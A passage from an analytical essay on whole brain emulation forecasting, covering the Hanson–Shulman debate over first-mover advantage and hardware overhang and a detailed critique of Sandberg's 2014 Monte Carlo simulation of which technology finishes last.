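Shulman added that a project with sole knowledge of a cheap design gets a far higher return on each research dollar than its rivals, and that selling the technology would mean losing control of it. Yudkowsky pointed out that many information companies keep their source code private and sell services. The economist James Miller accepted that the leader would earn more per dollar, but thought the lagging firm could raise whatever it needed if investors expected it to profit eventually. Shulman replied that this works only while courts enforce contracts and governments leave the firms alone. Creditors might be unable to collect from a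 firm that set off an intelligence explosion.

Miller's point seems right for a rival that is a year behind in ordinary business. But the leader in emulation has a large staff of experts who already know a working design, and a rival can't quickly buy one like it. The rival has to hire humans until it builds its own cheap emulation or somebody leaks one.

### Secrets and speed

Hanson expected the first project's innovations to leak to its rivals. He thought humans gained an enormous lead over other animals because innovations were hard to pass between species. Farmers and industrialists could learn from each other, so their leads were much smaller. He still held this view in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016*, where he said that Europeans were better than others at producing inventions during the Industrial Revolution, but their inventions spread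 because they needed to trade.

Shulman thought that a project could keep some secrets for at least a few months, as companies and armies often do. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, but it kept its secrets better from Nazi Germany. An emulation project could choose loyal people to scan, and it could sell the emulations' work while keeping the emulations on its own computers.

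The two men could agree on how long the lead would be and still disagree about how much it would matter. In the illustrative project above, knowledge grows two- to fourfold during a one-year lead, depending on *a*. With ten times the hardware, it grows 36-fold in that year when *a* is 0.5 and about 22,000-fold when *a* is 1. When *a* is 1.5, the equation breaks down before the year is over because knowledge becomes infinite.

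Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate recounts a similar point Yudkowsky made about speed. If the first emulations run a thousand times faster than people, a one-day lead gives them almost three years of thinking time. (Sotala writes that they could do a year's research in an hour, but at that speed they could do only about six weeks' worth.) If they run at a hundredth of human speed, a one-year lead gives each emulation less than four days, and being first brings no special advantage. Hanson's estimate of a year is therefore reassuring only if scarce computing keeps emulations slow.

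### When the finishing order matters

A week later, in *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson argued that the outcome depended on which obstacle fell last. If it was computing, he expected a fairly smooth transition. But if one group suddenly made the last modelling breakthrough when the necessary computers already cost far less than human wages, it could gain enormous wealth to use as it liked.

If computing power is the last obstacle to fall, Shulman's feedback can still begin, but probably not inside a single project. The first emulation would cost far more than an engineer's salary, and it may take years before one is cheap enough to replace an engineer. Competitors can use those years to copy the method, and falling computer prices help all of them. Several projects might then start staffing themselves with copies of emulated workers at about the same time.

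Miller described how such a period might begin in *Billion Dollar Bots*, another post from 22 November. A group with $300 million rents a thousand off-peak hours on about $3 billion of hardware instead of buying a machine. Its emulation needs ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. The demonstration has no commercial use, but everybody now expects cheap emulations within their lifetime. Miller feared that governments would use the time this slow start gave them to spend trillions on a race, with the American and Chinese militaries both taking risks that neither wanted.

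Hanson objected that nobody has to treat the technology as a race, and that a total war over it would happen only if enough people expected one. Shulman thought the danger lay in the technology as well as in people's expectations. Governments do not let private citizens own nuclear missiles, and he thought they were even less likely to knowingly let a firm keep a technology that could end most paid human work and upset the military balance. Hanson saw emulation as like any other invention that beats its competitors on cost. The order in which the obstacles are overcome affects how much time governments have to decide, but it doesn't determine whether they would seize the technology, regulate it or leave it to the market.

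It also doesn't settle whether copies would stay united. Shulman expected a workforce copied from a few like-minded people to form a more cohesive cartel than any in history, especially if the project tested copies for loyalty and regularly restored them from saved states. Hanson noted that twins fight and ideological movements split. He expected firms to choose people for their sanity and earning power, and thought those people were unlikely to be fanatically loyal as well. Regularly restoring copies from saved states would limit how far they drifted apart, but the project would lose some research with every reset unless the copies had written down what they knew.

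## 2010 to 2014: what follows from each technology finishing last

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) took the argument about finishing order further, with AI as the main subject. ("Singularity" here means an intelligence explosion, in which machines that improve themselves soon surpass human ability.) They examined a forecast by several well-known AI researchers that computers more powerful than a human brain would become cheap within a few decades. Programmers would then probably write human-level AI within another two decades, and before 2060.

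Critics usually attack the second step, because having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to program it. Sandberg gave them some support in *Why early singularities are softer*, his summary of the talk. He wrote that better hardware had helped with chess and computer vision, but better software had often helped more. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, while machine intelligence had improved far less.

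If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its makers can afford. They will have no spare computing power to run copies, and any intelligence explosion will at first go no faster than chips improve. If ideas are the limit, AI will come later and with a hardware overhang, meaning more computing power will be available than the first AI needs. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth.

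He added that brain emulation could have the same problem if neuroscience stalled. But if a faithful model has to track proteins, computers powerful enough to run it may not exist until very late, however quickly neuroscientists work. Emulation would then be late and gradual, contrary to his rule. The same would happen if chips stopped improving soon after they became good enough.

### How waiting time turns into copies

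Suppose that the price of computing halves every *d* years, and that a project's budget can just pay for the computing that one emulation needs at human speed. If scanning or modelling holds the project up for another *T* years, the price halves *T/d* times. When the emulation finally works, the number of copies the same money can run is

$$N = 2^{\,T/d}$$

With *d* = 2.5 and *T* = 20, the price halves eight times and the project can run 256 copies. It could instead run 16 copies at 16 times human speed. The number depends heavily on how fast prices fall:

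| Delay after computing is ready | Copies if prices halve every 1.5 years | Every 2.5 years | Every 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 years | about 100 | 16 | 4 |
| 20 years | about 10,000 | 256 | 16 |
| 30 years | about 1 million | 4,096 | 64 |

The formula assumes that prices fall steadily, that the budget stays the same, and that an emulation needs as much computing at the end of the delay as at the start. It leaves out electricity, buildings and staff, whose costs don't halve every few years.

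The option of 16 fast copies also relies on Hanson's assumption that cost rises only in proportion to speed. In the worst case, every processor needs signals from the whole brain at each step. A brain running 16 times faster then needs 16 times as many processors, each receiving data 16 times as often. Sixteen such emulations would move 16 times as much data as 256 copies at human speed, and the connections between processors might reach capacity long before the processors did.

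An overhang doesn't necessarily make emulations cheap. If the budget in the example is a billion dollars, each of the 256 copies uses $3.9 million of hardware. Spread over a five-year working life, that is almost $800,000 a year, which is more than almost all employees earn. After a delay of 30 years, the yearly cost would be about $49,000.

The size of the overhang also depends on the project's budget. A project with a million dollars can afford its first emulation about 25 years later than one with a billion. So when the billion-dollar project has a 20-year overhang, the million-dollar project is still five years away from running a single copy.

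Uncertainty about the level of detail has an equally large effect. At this rate of progress, every tenfold increase in the computing an emulation needs delays the hardware date by 8.3 years. If an emulation needed a thousand times more computing than expected, the 20-year overhang would become a five-year wait for better computers.

### Three possible endings

*IBM Unveils a New Brain Simulator* (Adee, 2009) reported in November 2009 that IBM researchers had simulated more neurons and synapses than a cat's brain contains. The simulation did not copy any particular cat's brain, and it took 500 seconds to simulate five seconds of activity. Hanson responded with a blog post, *Bad Emulation Advance*, which compares what would happen if computing power, scanning or modelling were ready last.

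Nick Bostrom discussed whether emulation would arrive with warning in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the book on which *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* is based. Neither he nor Hanson gave odds for the three cases. Sandberg tried to estimate them with a simulation in 2014.

| | Compute-last | Scan-last | Model-last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Probably decades of animal emulations, then slow human ones | Larger and larger animal emulations, unless somebody suddenly pays for many more scanners | Possibly very little |
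| Emulations at the start | One or a few | As many as the spare hardware can run | As many as the spare hardware can run |
| First developer's lead | Long if its rivals are much poorer, but of little use at first | Large until another team completes a scan | Large until the method gets out |
| People copied | Many to choose from, but few running | One or a few, copied many times | Anyone already scanned, if the scans recorded the right things |

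### If computing power comes last

Bostrom describes a ladder of species from the roundworm through the honeybee, mouse and rhesus monkey to the human. After the roundworm, he thinks, the remaining gaps are mostly a matter of brain size. A mouse has roughly a thousandth as many neurons as a person. If emulating a mouse takes proportionally less computing and the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, a project could run a mouse emulation at full speed about 25 years before it could run a human one.

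Slow human emulations would come next. The same project could afford one at a hundredth of human speed nearly 17 years before it could afford one at full speed, and one at a tenth of human speed about eight years before. People following the field would therefore have little reason to be surprised.

But such slow emulations would be hard to test. At a hundredth of human speed, a mood disturbance that develops over a month would take more than eight years to appear. Developers could find many faults in animal emulations first, but not faults in language or long-term planning. They might therefore still be correcting the human model when full-speed computers arrived. Modelling would then finish last, though probably with a much smaller overhang than if it had delayed emulation from the beginning.

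Hanson prefers that computing hardware finish last because, as he had argued in 2008, this would make the transition smooth. On a fixed budget, cheaper hardware alone would double the number of emulations every 2.5 years. He also worries less about unequal access in this case, because many firms compete to make computers and sell them to anyone who can pay.

But some can pay much more than others. At the same rate of progress, a rival with half the leader's budget would get its first emulation 2.5 years after the leader, and one with a tenth of the budget more than eight years after. The leader would have a longer head start than the year Hanson allowed in 2008. For much of that time it would have only a handful of emulations that cost more than they could earn. That would limit what a company could do with the lead, but a government that wanted a few tireless weapons designers might not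 care about the loss.

The people copied could be quite varied, because scanning would already be routine. Whoever owned the computers could choose among many scanned brains and run those whose time was worth most. Adding a different person would cost no more than adding another copy of someone already running.

### If scanning comes last

Bostrom expects some warning in this case too, because researchers could emulate small brains while they were still learning to scan large ones. Hanson also regards scanning as fairly gradual, but he points out that the industry is small, so a surprise investment could speed it up suddenly. A human brain has far more tissue to image than a mouse brain, but a rich buyer could order a thousand microscopes and run them side by side. The gap between mouse and human emulation, which lasts decades in the compute-last case, might then shrink to the time needed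 to build and use the microscopes.

Hanson also calls scans "lumpy", because the first complete one can supply every spare computer in the world. He thinks this could lead to "billions, even trillions, of copies of the first scanned human". An ordinary overhang could not produce those numbers. If prices halve every 2.5 years, a budget that initially pays for one emulation would take 75 years to pay for a billion, and a budget a thousand times as large would take 50. Hanson's billions are more plausible eventually, once factories have had time to build the computers, than in the first month.

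He fears that the first few people scanned could fill most of the niches in the economy before a team scans the hundredth. The team with the first scan might also gain great power, unless it had already made agreements with other teams. Both outcomes require employers to take on emulations faster than laboratories can produce new scans. In 2008 Hanson had expected regulators and employers to take months or years to adjust. If a scanning centre could finish one brain a year, or ten, later candidates would arrive while most jobs were still open.

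People scanned later might be better workers than the first. The simplest scanning method requires a dead brain, and a team making its first attempt might care more about how well the tissue was preserved than about the person's career. Employers might soon replace the first template with somebody more talented or easier to work with. The pool of templates would start out narrow but could soon widen.

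A commenter on *Bad Emulation Advance* asked why anyone would need to scan an adult, since developers with a good enough model of the brain could run a baby and teach it. They would still need a newborn's wiring, either from a scan or from an understanding of how brains grow, which requires much more than knowing how cells behave. Bostrom counts an infant-like emulation that can learn as one of the lower grades of success. At 16 times human speed, 18 years of childhood would take less than 14 months, but no human parent could keep up with the child. If developers solved that problem, a shortage of scanned adults would not hold back the workforce.

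### If modelling comes last

Both Hanson and Bostrom thought emulation was most likely to take people by surprise if working neuron models came last. Bostrom imagines researchers who have plenty of scans and fast computers but can't get their neuron models to work. The simulated brain behaves like one having a severe seizure. Then somebody fixes the last fault, and the simulation becomes a functioning mind. Even researchers who published everything might not know how many faults were left or how long each would take to fix.

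Animal emulations would give less warning here than in the other two cases. If the missing knowledge concerns something all mammalian neurons share, the same fault would ruin both the mouse and human models, and researchers would already have the scans and computers for both when they corrected it. They would presumably still try the mouse first, because it is cheaper and raises fewer ethical problems, but a working mouse emulation might precede a human one by only a few months.

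Whether modelling ends in a surprise depends on what limits it. Hanson expects a surprise because progress in cell modelling could come in "a sudden burst of insight". *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, instead names a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to better models. The capacity to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. If modellers mainly lack measurements, outsiders can follow their progress much as they follow progress in scanning, though they may not know how much data is enough.

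If modelling succeeded last, many scans would already be in storage, or at least scanners would be ready to make them. Eckersley and Sandberg thought it might be safer for scanning to come before a full scientific understanding of the brain, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger. They considered this point weaker than their others and more dependent on the scenario. Their reasoning seems to favour the order that Hanson liked least, but he was worried about a different danger, how suddenly one group might gain power. A large stock of scans reduces the risk that nearly all emulations are copies of one or two people, but it does not slow the arrival of emulation.

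However, old scans may be useless. If the breakthrough is the discovery that some receptor or protein matters, as with Sandberg and Bostrom's silent synapses, scans that didn't record it will lack the data an emulation needs. Teams would have to label the molecule in fresh tissue and scan again, so scanning would become the last obstacle and everyone else would get some notice. The most abrupt arrival therefore requires that existing scans already include the details that turn out to matter.

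The first developer's lead would depend on keeping its modelling breakthrough secret. The breakthrough might leak quickly, because it might consist of a few equations that an employee could memorise, whereas a rival who wanted to copy a scanning centre would have to build one. Until the secret leaked, the team could run as many copies of an emulation as it could find computers for. Hanson expected this to cause large inequalities in economic and military power between teams, and to hurt the workers whom emulations replaced.

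A big overhang also makes funding less important. Bostrom notes, in a later chapter on AI, that cheap hardware removes one of the advantages large projects have over small ones. The same would apply to emulation, so a university group could be first, and dozens of others could follow within weeks of a leak. It would be harder for one team to stay ahead and for a government to know which teams to watch.

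### Which technology to speed up

Hanson concluded from his comparison that DARPA, the American military's research agency, was funding exactly the wrong research. It was spending at least $40 million on a brain-like processor meant to simulate 10 billion neurons on a kilowatt of power or less. He wanted the money to go to cell modelling instead, because he thought special hardware of this kind made it less likely that computing would be ready last.

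His complaint is only partly right. As long as computing is the last obstacle, faster chips bring emulation forward without creating an overhang. They make its arrival more sudden only once scanning or modelling becomes the last obstacle instead.

Eckersley and Sandberg similarly concluded, in broader terms, that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, while processors are slower. Slowing chip progress or speeding up whatever is holding emulation back would reduce an overhang. In the example with 256 copies, bringing the last technology forward by five years cuts the number to 64. Slowing the world's chip industry so that prices halve every three years instead of every 2.5 throughout the delay cuts it only to about 100. In 2010 Sandberg asked who would want to slow Moore's law (the long-running trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips), and Bostrom also doubted that anyone had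 much influence over it. Scanning and neuroscience, by contrast, are small enough fields for one large donor to make a difference.

The donor would have to choose the right field, because only work on the slowest technology brings emulation forward. If the slowest is one of Alstott's overlooked prerequisites, money for cell modelling could be as misdirected as money for chips. He also says that forecasts of each technology don't have to be precise to reveal a bottleneck, because a technology far behind the others will stand out even in noisy estimates.

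Choosing the field is only part of the policy question, because copies can run on computers that their owner didn't pay for. Eckersley and Sandberg thought emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over processor time. If processor time is easy to steal, they expected emulation to be more destabilising for relations between countries. The formula for *N* counts only what a budget can buy, but a group with one working emulation that was able to break into data centres could run far more copies than it could afford.

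Security also affects whether researchers should publish their methods. Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that openness makes emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run it, but may make it more dangerous if they can't. Open methods keep one team from holding the only working design, but if the computers are insecure, they also give the design to thieves. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured open research and free software.

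In May 2014, OpenWorm was crowdfunding a complete software model of the roundworm *C. elegans*. With 11 hours left in the campaign, the person who started the forum thread *OpenWorm and differential technological development* had pledged $250 and wondered whether Hanson's post was a good enough reason to give more. ("Differential technological development" means speeding up safer technologies relative to dangerous ones.) The project's coordinator agreed that cell modelling had received too little investment. He added that OpenWorm published its results openly, whereas a private developer might keep the same work to itself.

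The thread's author was less sure by then, because better cell models might help somebody build an AI that borrowed the brain's methods without copying any person's values. Such an AI might be harder to make safe than one designed from mathematical principles. A sceptic answered that cell simulation would lead to a very gradual transition, and that the sooner it advanced, the weaker the computers it would run on. The thread's author objected that if cell simulation became a big enough business, chipmakers might design processors for it, and the hardware would then catch up faster than general trends suggest.

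Bostrom also worried about this spillover. Like Byrnes later, he thought brain-inspired AI might well come before a complete emulation, and he saw reason to think it would be worse than the AI people would otherwise have built. A donor who funded emulation because it seemed safest could then end up helping to produce the most dangerous kind of AI. He also doubted that an earlier arrival was better, because a later one would leave more time to work out how to control machines more intelligent than people. Even if emulation succeeded, there would still be a second transition, from emulations to more powerful AI.

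Sandberg had considered the same spillover in 2010 and thought it would be relatively good. He reasoned that if a lack of ideas was holding AI back, ideas from the brain would bring it sooner, when there was less spare hardware for it to use. He and Bostrom agreed that the spillover was possible but disagreed about which was more dangerous, an AI with a brain-like design or a later AI with a large hardware overhang, and neither had a way to measure one danger against the other.

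The forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* sides with Bostrom. It argues that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be bad, because the partial results would mainly help AI developers. Most programmes that make progress will stop in that range. This is a serious problem for Hanson's advice, since a donor can pay for better cell models now but can't guarantee that anyone will finish the emulation.

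## 2014: a simulation of which obstacle falls last

Sandberg's 2014 simulation, which Hanson had encouraged him to write up, estimates how likely each of the three endings is. It uses the Monte Carlo method, in which a program draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the outcome, and repeats this many times. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios and counted how often each technology was ready last.

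### What the program draws

Each scenario starts with a randomly drawn level of detail. Sandberg centres the draw on detailed electrophysiology, around level 5 in the roadmap, and lets it vary by about one level. He chose that centre because the 2007 workshop had favoured levels near it. The level determines how much processing an emulation needs, and a difference of one level can change the requirement ten-thousandfold. Sandberg and Bostrom had estimated 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second for a spiking network (level 4), 10<sup>22</sup> for electrophysiology, 10<sup>25</sup> for the metabolome and 10<sup>26</sup> for the proteome.

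The program then draws a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. The draw is uniform on a logarithmic scale, so a budget between $1 million and $10 million is as likely as one between $100 million and $1 billion. If *C* is the processing an emulation needs, *B* the budget and *M*(*t*) the processing that a dollar buys in year *t*, computing power becomes sufficient when

$$M(T_{\text{computing}}) \times B = C$$

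To project *M* forward, Sandberg fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to historical data on computing power per dollar that Koh and Magee published in 2006. He chose a curve that levels off because physical limits must eventually slow progress. For each scenario he refitted the curve to a random sample of the data points, so the ceiling differs between scenarios.

Scanning and modelling start on the same date, at some point in the 30 years after 2014, when researchers move from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. Sandberg expected scanning to take about a decade from then, like the Human Genome Project, and drew its duration from a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of ten years. He dropped the minus sign from negative draws, which raises the average to nearly 12 years. In about one scenario in ten, a team can scan a human brain less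 than two years after the industrial effort begins.

He thought modelling was the hardest part to estimate and gave its date a standard deviation of 30 years. In the simulation, emulation arrives on the latest of the three dates.

### One invented scenario

Suppose the program draws electrophysiology and a budget of $100 million. The project can afford an emulation once a dollar buys 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. Computing power per dollar improves tenfold every five years and reaches that level in 2040. Serious research begins in 2024. Scanning takes 13 years and is ready in 2037, while modelling takes 31 years and is ready in 2055. Emulation therefore arrives in 2055, and the scenario counts as model-last. By then computers have improved for another 15 years, so $100 million would run 1,000 emulations.

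If only the level of detail changes, from electrophysiology to the proteome, the computing requirement rises 10,000-fold and computers need another 20 years to meet it. Emulation then arrives in 2060, computing power is the last obstacle to fall, and $100 million runs exactly one emulation. If computing power per dollar instead levels off at 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, it never reaches the 10<sup>18</sup> that this version needs, and emulation never arrives.

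The dates refer to emulations running at human speed, so if computing power is the last obstacle to fall, slower emulations could exist well before the date the program records.

### Dates and finishing orders

Sandberg revised the paper twice, and the results differ between versions. In version 1.2, emulation arrives before 2064 in half of the scenarios in which it ever arrives. It arrives before 2053 in a quarter of them and before 2080 in three quarters, but before 2040 in only 2.4%.

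In 20% of all scenarios, computers never become good enough. Including those scenarios, the chance of emulation is about 40% by 2064 and about 60% by 2080. Sandberg warned against treating the 20% as a serious estimate. The simulation also assumes that brains are computable and that scans can capture what matters. Any chance that emulation is impossible for some other reason would lower all these figures.

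People who repeat the forecast sometimes drop the condition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives emulation a probability of about 50% by 2064 without mentioning the scenarios in which it never succeeds, and credits the number to the 2008 roadmap.

Computing power was the last obstacle to fall in 56% of scenarios, modelling in 35% and scanning in 8%. Emulation also tended to arrive later when computing power came last. In the simulation, serious research starts within 30 years, so scanning and modelling are usually finished by the second half of the century, and many of the late arrivals are scenarios in which emulating a brain takes a very large amount of computing power. These scenarios are exceptions to Sandberg's 2010 rule that late arrivals are abrupt.

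### Overshoot

Sandberg measured how suddenly emulations could become numerous by calculating what he called overshoot, the number of human-speed emulations that $1 million can run when emulation first becomes possible. He chose $1 million because he thought an emulation at about that price would begin to compete with human workers. In the invented model-last scenario, $100 million runs 1,000 emulations, so the overshoot is 10.

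When computing power is the last obstacle to fall, the first project spends its whole budget on one emulation. The overshoot is 0.001 if the budget is $1 billion and 1 if it is $1 million. Every such scenario falls between these values because of how Sandberg defined overshoot and limited the budget. A wider range of budgets would have produced a wider range of overshoots.

The other two cases have no such upper limit. Sandberg reports that the densest half of his plotted scenarios have overshoots below 1,000. But more than half of the plotted scenarios are compute-last and can't exceed 1, so this figure is a poor guide to the typical overshoot when scanning or modelling comes last. A quarter of the overshoots reach several billion and a tenth reach 10<sup>16</sup>. If those are fractions of all the plotted scenarios, more than half of the scan-last and model-last scenarios have overshoots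 of several billion or more.

An overshoot of 10<sup>16</sup> means ten billion emulations for a dollar. Sandberg was unsure how plausible such cases are. They occur when the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after chips have improved for a long time.

Energy use is a strong reason to doubt the computing scenarios. In the median scenario, a dollar in 2100 buys 7.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules, which is called the Landauer limit. If each instruction erased a single bit, a dollar's worth of hardware would draw more than two megawatts. The electricity would cost far more than the machine, unless engineers learned to compute almost entirely without erasing bits.

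Sandberg knew about this limit and projected energy use separately. In most scenarios an emulation needs much more energy than a living brain, and in some it needs more than the world's electricity production at the time. But he didn't include energy costs in the arrival dates or the overshoot. He also sampled energy efficiency independently of computing power, although he thought the two would probably improve together. Some emulations that count as affordable in the simulation would therefore use more electricity than anyone could pay for.

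### How much depends on the computing curve

Versions 1.0 and 1.1 used a different set of historical prices, which the economist William Nordhaus compiled in 2001. Version 1.2 keeps the results based on those prices in an appendix, and a second appendix replaces the S-shaped curve with an exponential that never levels off.

| Curve for computing power per dollar | Never arrives | Median arrival, if it arrives | Compute-last | Model-last | Scan-last |
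| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S-curve, Koh and Magee's data | 20% | 2064 | 56% | 35% | 8% |
| S-curve, Nordhaus's data | 51% | 2059 | 32% | 51% | 17% |
| Plain exponential | 0% | 2115 | usually | seldom | seldom |

The first two rows seem to give opposite answers mostly because the shares leave out the scenarios in which emulation never arrives. With Nordhaus's data, modelling is the most likely technology to finish last, and emulation arrives slightly earlier. The shares evidently cover only successful scenarios, since the 51% that never succeed can't be part of the 32% in which compute finishes last.

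Insufficient computing power causes all the failures. When these are included, computing is the slowest technology in 65% of all scenarios with Koh and Magee's data and 67% with Nordhaus's. Modelling is slowest in 28% and 25%, and scanning in 6% and 8%. The two datasets therefore give similar results for which technology is the biggest obstacle, but differ on whether the scenarios that need the most computing end in a late arrival or none. The shares in the table, which exclude the failures, are the relevant ones for judging how suddenly emulation would arrive if it does arrive, and they depend heavily on where the curve levels off.

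Historical data provide very little evidence about that. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) notes that both datasets draw largely on an earlier collection by the roboticist Hans Moravec, but the median forecast for 2100 is more than a trillion times higher with one than with the other. Even within the Koh and Magee version, the 90% range for 2100 spans 37 powers of ten. At the top of that range, a dollar buys 3 × 10<sup>52</sup> instructions per second. Sandberg used an S-curve because of physical limits on computing, and he cites one of about 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second for a kilogram of matter. Some of his curves therefore level off only after passing that kind of limit.

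Although the exponential has no ceiling, the projected arrival of emulation is half a century later with it than with the curve that has one, because a single exponential has to fit slow decades as well as fast ones. In an extended version of Koh and Magee's data, AI Impacts found that computing power per dollar took about 20 years to grow tenfold before 1940, about five years on average since then, and about four years early this century. The average over the whole period is about 7.3 years.

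Starting from the roughly 630 MIPS that a dollar bought in 2014 in that dataset, and treating an instruction as equivalent to an operation, a $100 million project could afford a human emulation in these years:

| Time for a tenfold improvement | Spiking network | Electrophysiology | Metabolome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | 2019 | 2035 | 2047 |
| 5 years | 2020 | 2040 | 2055 |
| 7.3 years | 2023 | 2052 | 2074 |

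At the fastest pace, computers would be ready for an electrophysiological emulation by the mid-2030s, and scanning or modelling would usually be the last obstacle. Sandberg accepted that faster exponential growth would have this effect. It would also make the forecast less certain, because the outcome would depend on the inputs he knew least about. A slower pace would have the opposite effect, and AI Impacts found that the cheapest hardware was improving only tenfold every 10 to 16 years between 2011 and 2017.

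There may also be a mistake in the units. Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10<sup>27</sup> MIPS, which he describes as roughly the proteome level. The roadmap's figure for the proteome is 10<sup>26</sup> operations per second, or about 10<sup>20</sup> MIPS. The results are unaffected if the mistake is only in the text. But if the program used the roadmap's numbers without converting them, it set the computing requirement about a million times too high. At a tenfold improvement every four years, the simulation would then have computing power arrive 24 years too late and be the last obstacle in far too many scenarios.

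### Hanson's objection to a cost floor

Hanson welcomed the paper but objected to the shape of its computing curve. He quoted a median of 2059 and a 10% chance of emulation before 2040. Those results come from Nordhaus's data in version 1.0 or 1.1, so he was discussing one of those versions. In both, the cost of computing approached a permanent floor by about 2040. Hanson noticed that this implied a big chance that emulation would never be affordable, and complained that Sandberg hadn't said how big. Version 1.2 gave that chance as 51% with Nordhaus's data.

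Hanson found this very implausible. He could believe that computing costs would fall more slowly in future, but not that they would soon stop falling for good while artificial devices still cost far more than brains, which evolution had hardly optimised. He also pointed out that the simulation's budget never grows, as though the economy had stopped growing.

One commenter thought he had misread the comparison. The simulation implies that growing a protein may always be cheaper than calculating what it does, which is much easier to believe than that brains will always be cheaper than computers at thinking. It doesn't imply the latter, because engineers could still build cheap machines that do the same work as a brain by some other method. This is a fair defence of the scenarios that need protein-level detail, but many of the failed runs in the Nordhaus version probably needed less detail.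 In that version, a dollar in 2100 buys a median of only 6.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, so a project with $10 million couldn't afford an electrophysiological emulation.

Another suggestion in the comments was to let the growth rate change once more in the future and draw the new rate at random. Sandberg tried curves made of several exponentials and found they could bend in any direction after the last data point without fitting the past any worse. The best he could do was assume the latest rate would continue forever, which he found unsatisfactory. He considered asking experts where computing would level off, since he already relied on the workshop's opinion about the level of detail, but wondered how far to trust them.

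The exponential in version 1.2 removes the floor, and with it the scenarios that never succeed. But it doesn't really test Hanson's view, because it assumes both that costs fall forever and that they fall more slowly than in recent decades, and Hanson had argued only for the first. His point about budgets matters less for most dates. Budgets growing by 3% a year would be about 13 times larger by 2100, which would make enough computing affordable roughly five years earlier if prices were still falling quickly. Once prices had stopped falling, though, only growing budgets could eventually make it affordable in scenarios where it otherwise never would be.

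### Guesses about scanning and modelling

The curves for computing power start from measurements, but the dates for scanning and modelling come from Sandberg's judgement. He described the whole simulation as in many ways just a combination of his own guesses. Running it 100,000 times calculates the consequences of those guesses precisely but doesn't make the guesses more accurate.

The 8% share for scanning is probably too low, because the simulation limits spending on computing but not on scanning. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2008 that the two factors most likely to hold back large-scale simulations were computing power and money for large automated facilities to scan and process brains. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning one human brain with current technology would cost between $4 billion and $100 billion. A project with $100 million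 to spend on scanning would have to wait for that cost to fall 40- to 1,000-fold. Sandberg suggested adding a scanning budget to a later version of the simulation.

The simulation also leaves out feedback between scanning and modelling, which start on the same date but then advance separately. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed several forecasts of advanced AI, criticised the simulation for treating its components as independent, which is not quite right because of the shared start date. Feedback would make both technologies arrive earlier, so computing power would be the last obstacle more often.

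The level of detail should affect all three dates, but in the simulation it changes only the computing date. Some protein-level scenarios that the program counts as compute-last would therefore really be scan-last. Coarse models require more understanding, which might delay modelling when computers are already more than adequate and so make overshoot even larger.

Modelling is harder to forecast than scanning. Sandberg could compare scanning with other projects that scaled up a way of measuring something. For modelling, he wrote, nobody will know which past projects are comparable until researchers have learned a great deal about the problem, which will be too late for the comparison to be useful. He hoped that dividing the problem into smaller parts would remove some of the uncertainty. The 30-year spread is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but it also largely determines how many model-last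 scenarios have a large overhang.

Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, thought the two most uncertain factors were tiny probes that could record from neurons in a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation would become cooperative or competitive. They judged that emulation would most likely be achieved by 2063. That date is almost the same as Sandberg's median, but his simulation doesn't include either of their main uncertainties as a variable, so the agreement adds little support.

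Adding one of Alstott's overlooked prerequisites to the simulation could delay emulation but never bring it forward. If the prerequisite had nothing to do with computers, adding it would also increase the overshoot.

The missing prerequisite could also be part of computing. Sandberg's simulation checks only processing speed, because he expected memory to be large enough many years earlier. Zanichelli and colleagues identify the movement of data, and the delays it causes, as the main constraint on brain simulation. For 30 years, processors have improved far faster than memory and the links between chips. A computer might therefore pass Sandberg's test and still be unable to run an emulation at human speed. In that case, computing would be the last obstacle to fall more often than he estimated.

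These errors bias the result in different directions, and nobody has worked out their combined effect. The simulation can't establish that computing power has a 56% chance of being last, or even that it is the most likely technology to be last. It does show that a single set of reasonable-looking assumptions can produce both a lone emulation on a billion-dollar machine and an immediate population of billions. It also shows that uncertainty about modelling produces large overhangs even when computing power is last more often than not. When Epoch AI's staff rated five models for predicting transformative AI, they gave the simulation a weight of 0.03 out of 1, partly because transformative AI doesn't require brain emulation.

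Sandberg meant the simulation as a first tool that others could update, and one update requires no new research. If industrial-scale work was equally likely to start in any year of the 30-year window, it started before 2026 in about 40% of the scenarios. If that work still hasn't begun, those scenarios are wrong. Removing them moves the average start from 2029 to about 2035 and delays scanning and modelling by six years, but doesn't change the computing dates. Computing is then the last obstacle in a smaller share of the scenarios, and the overshoot in the others is larger.

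## Computing power from 2008 to 2026

Sandberg's simulation extended a price series that ended years before he used it. As of December 2026, a more direct test of whether computing power is sufficient is to divide the total computing power of the world's AI chips by what one emulation needs. At their theoretical speeds, the chips could run about 40,000 human brains built from simple spiking neurons, about four at the level of electrophysiology, or less than a hundredth of one if the model has to track cell chemistry. Real simulations fall far short of theoretical speeds, so all of these numbers are probably too high.

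### What one emulation needs

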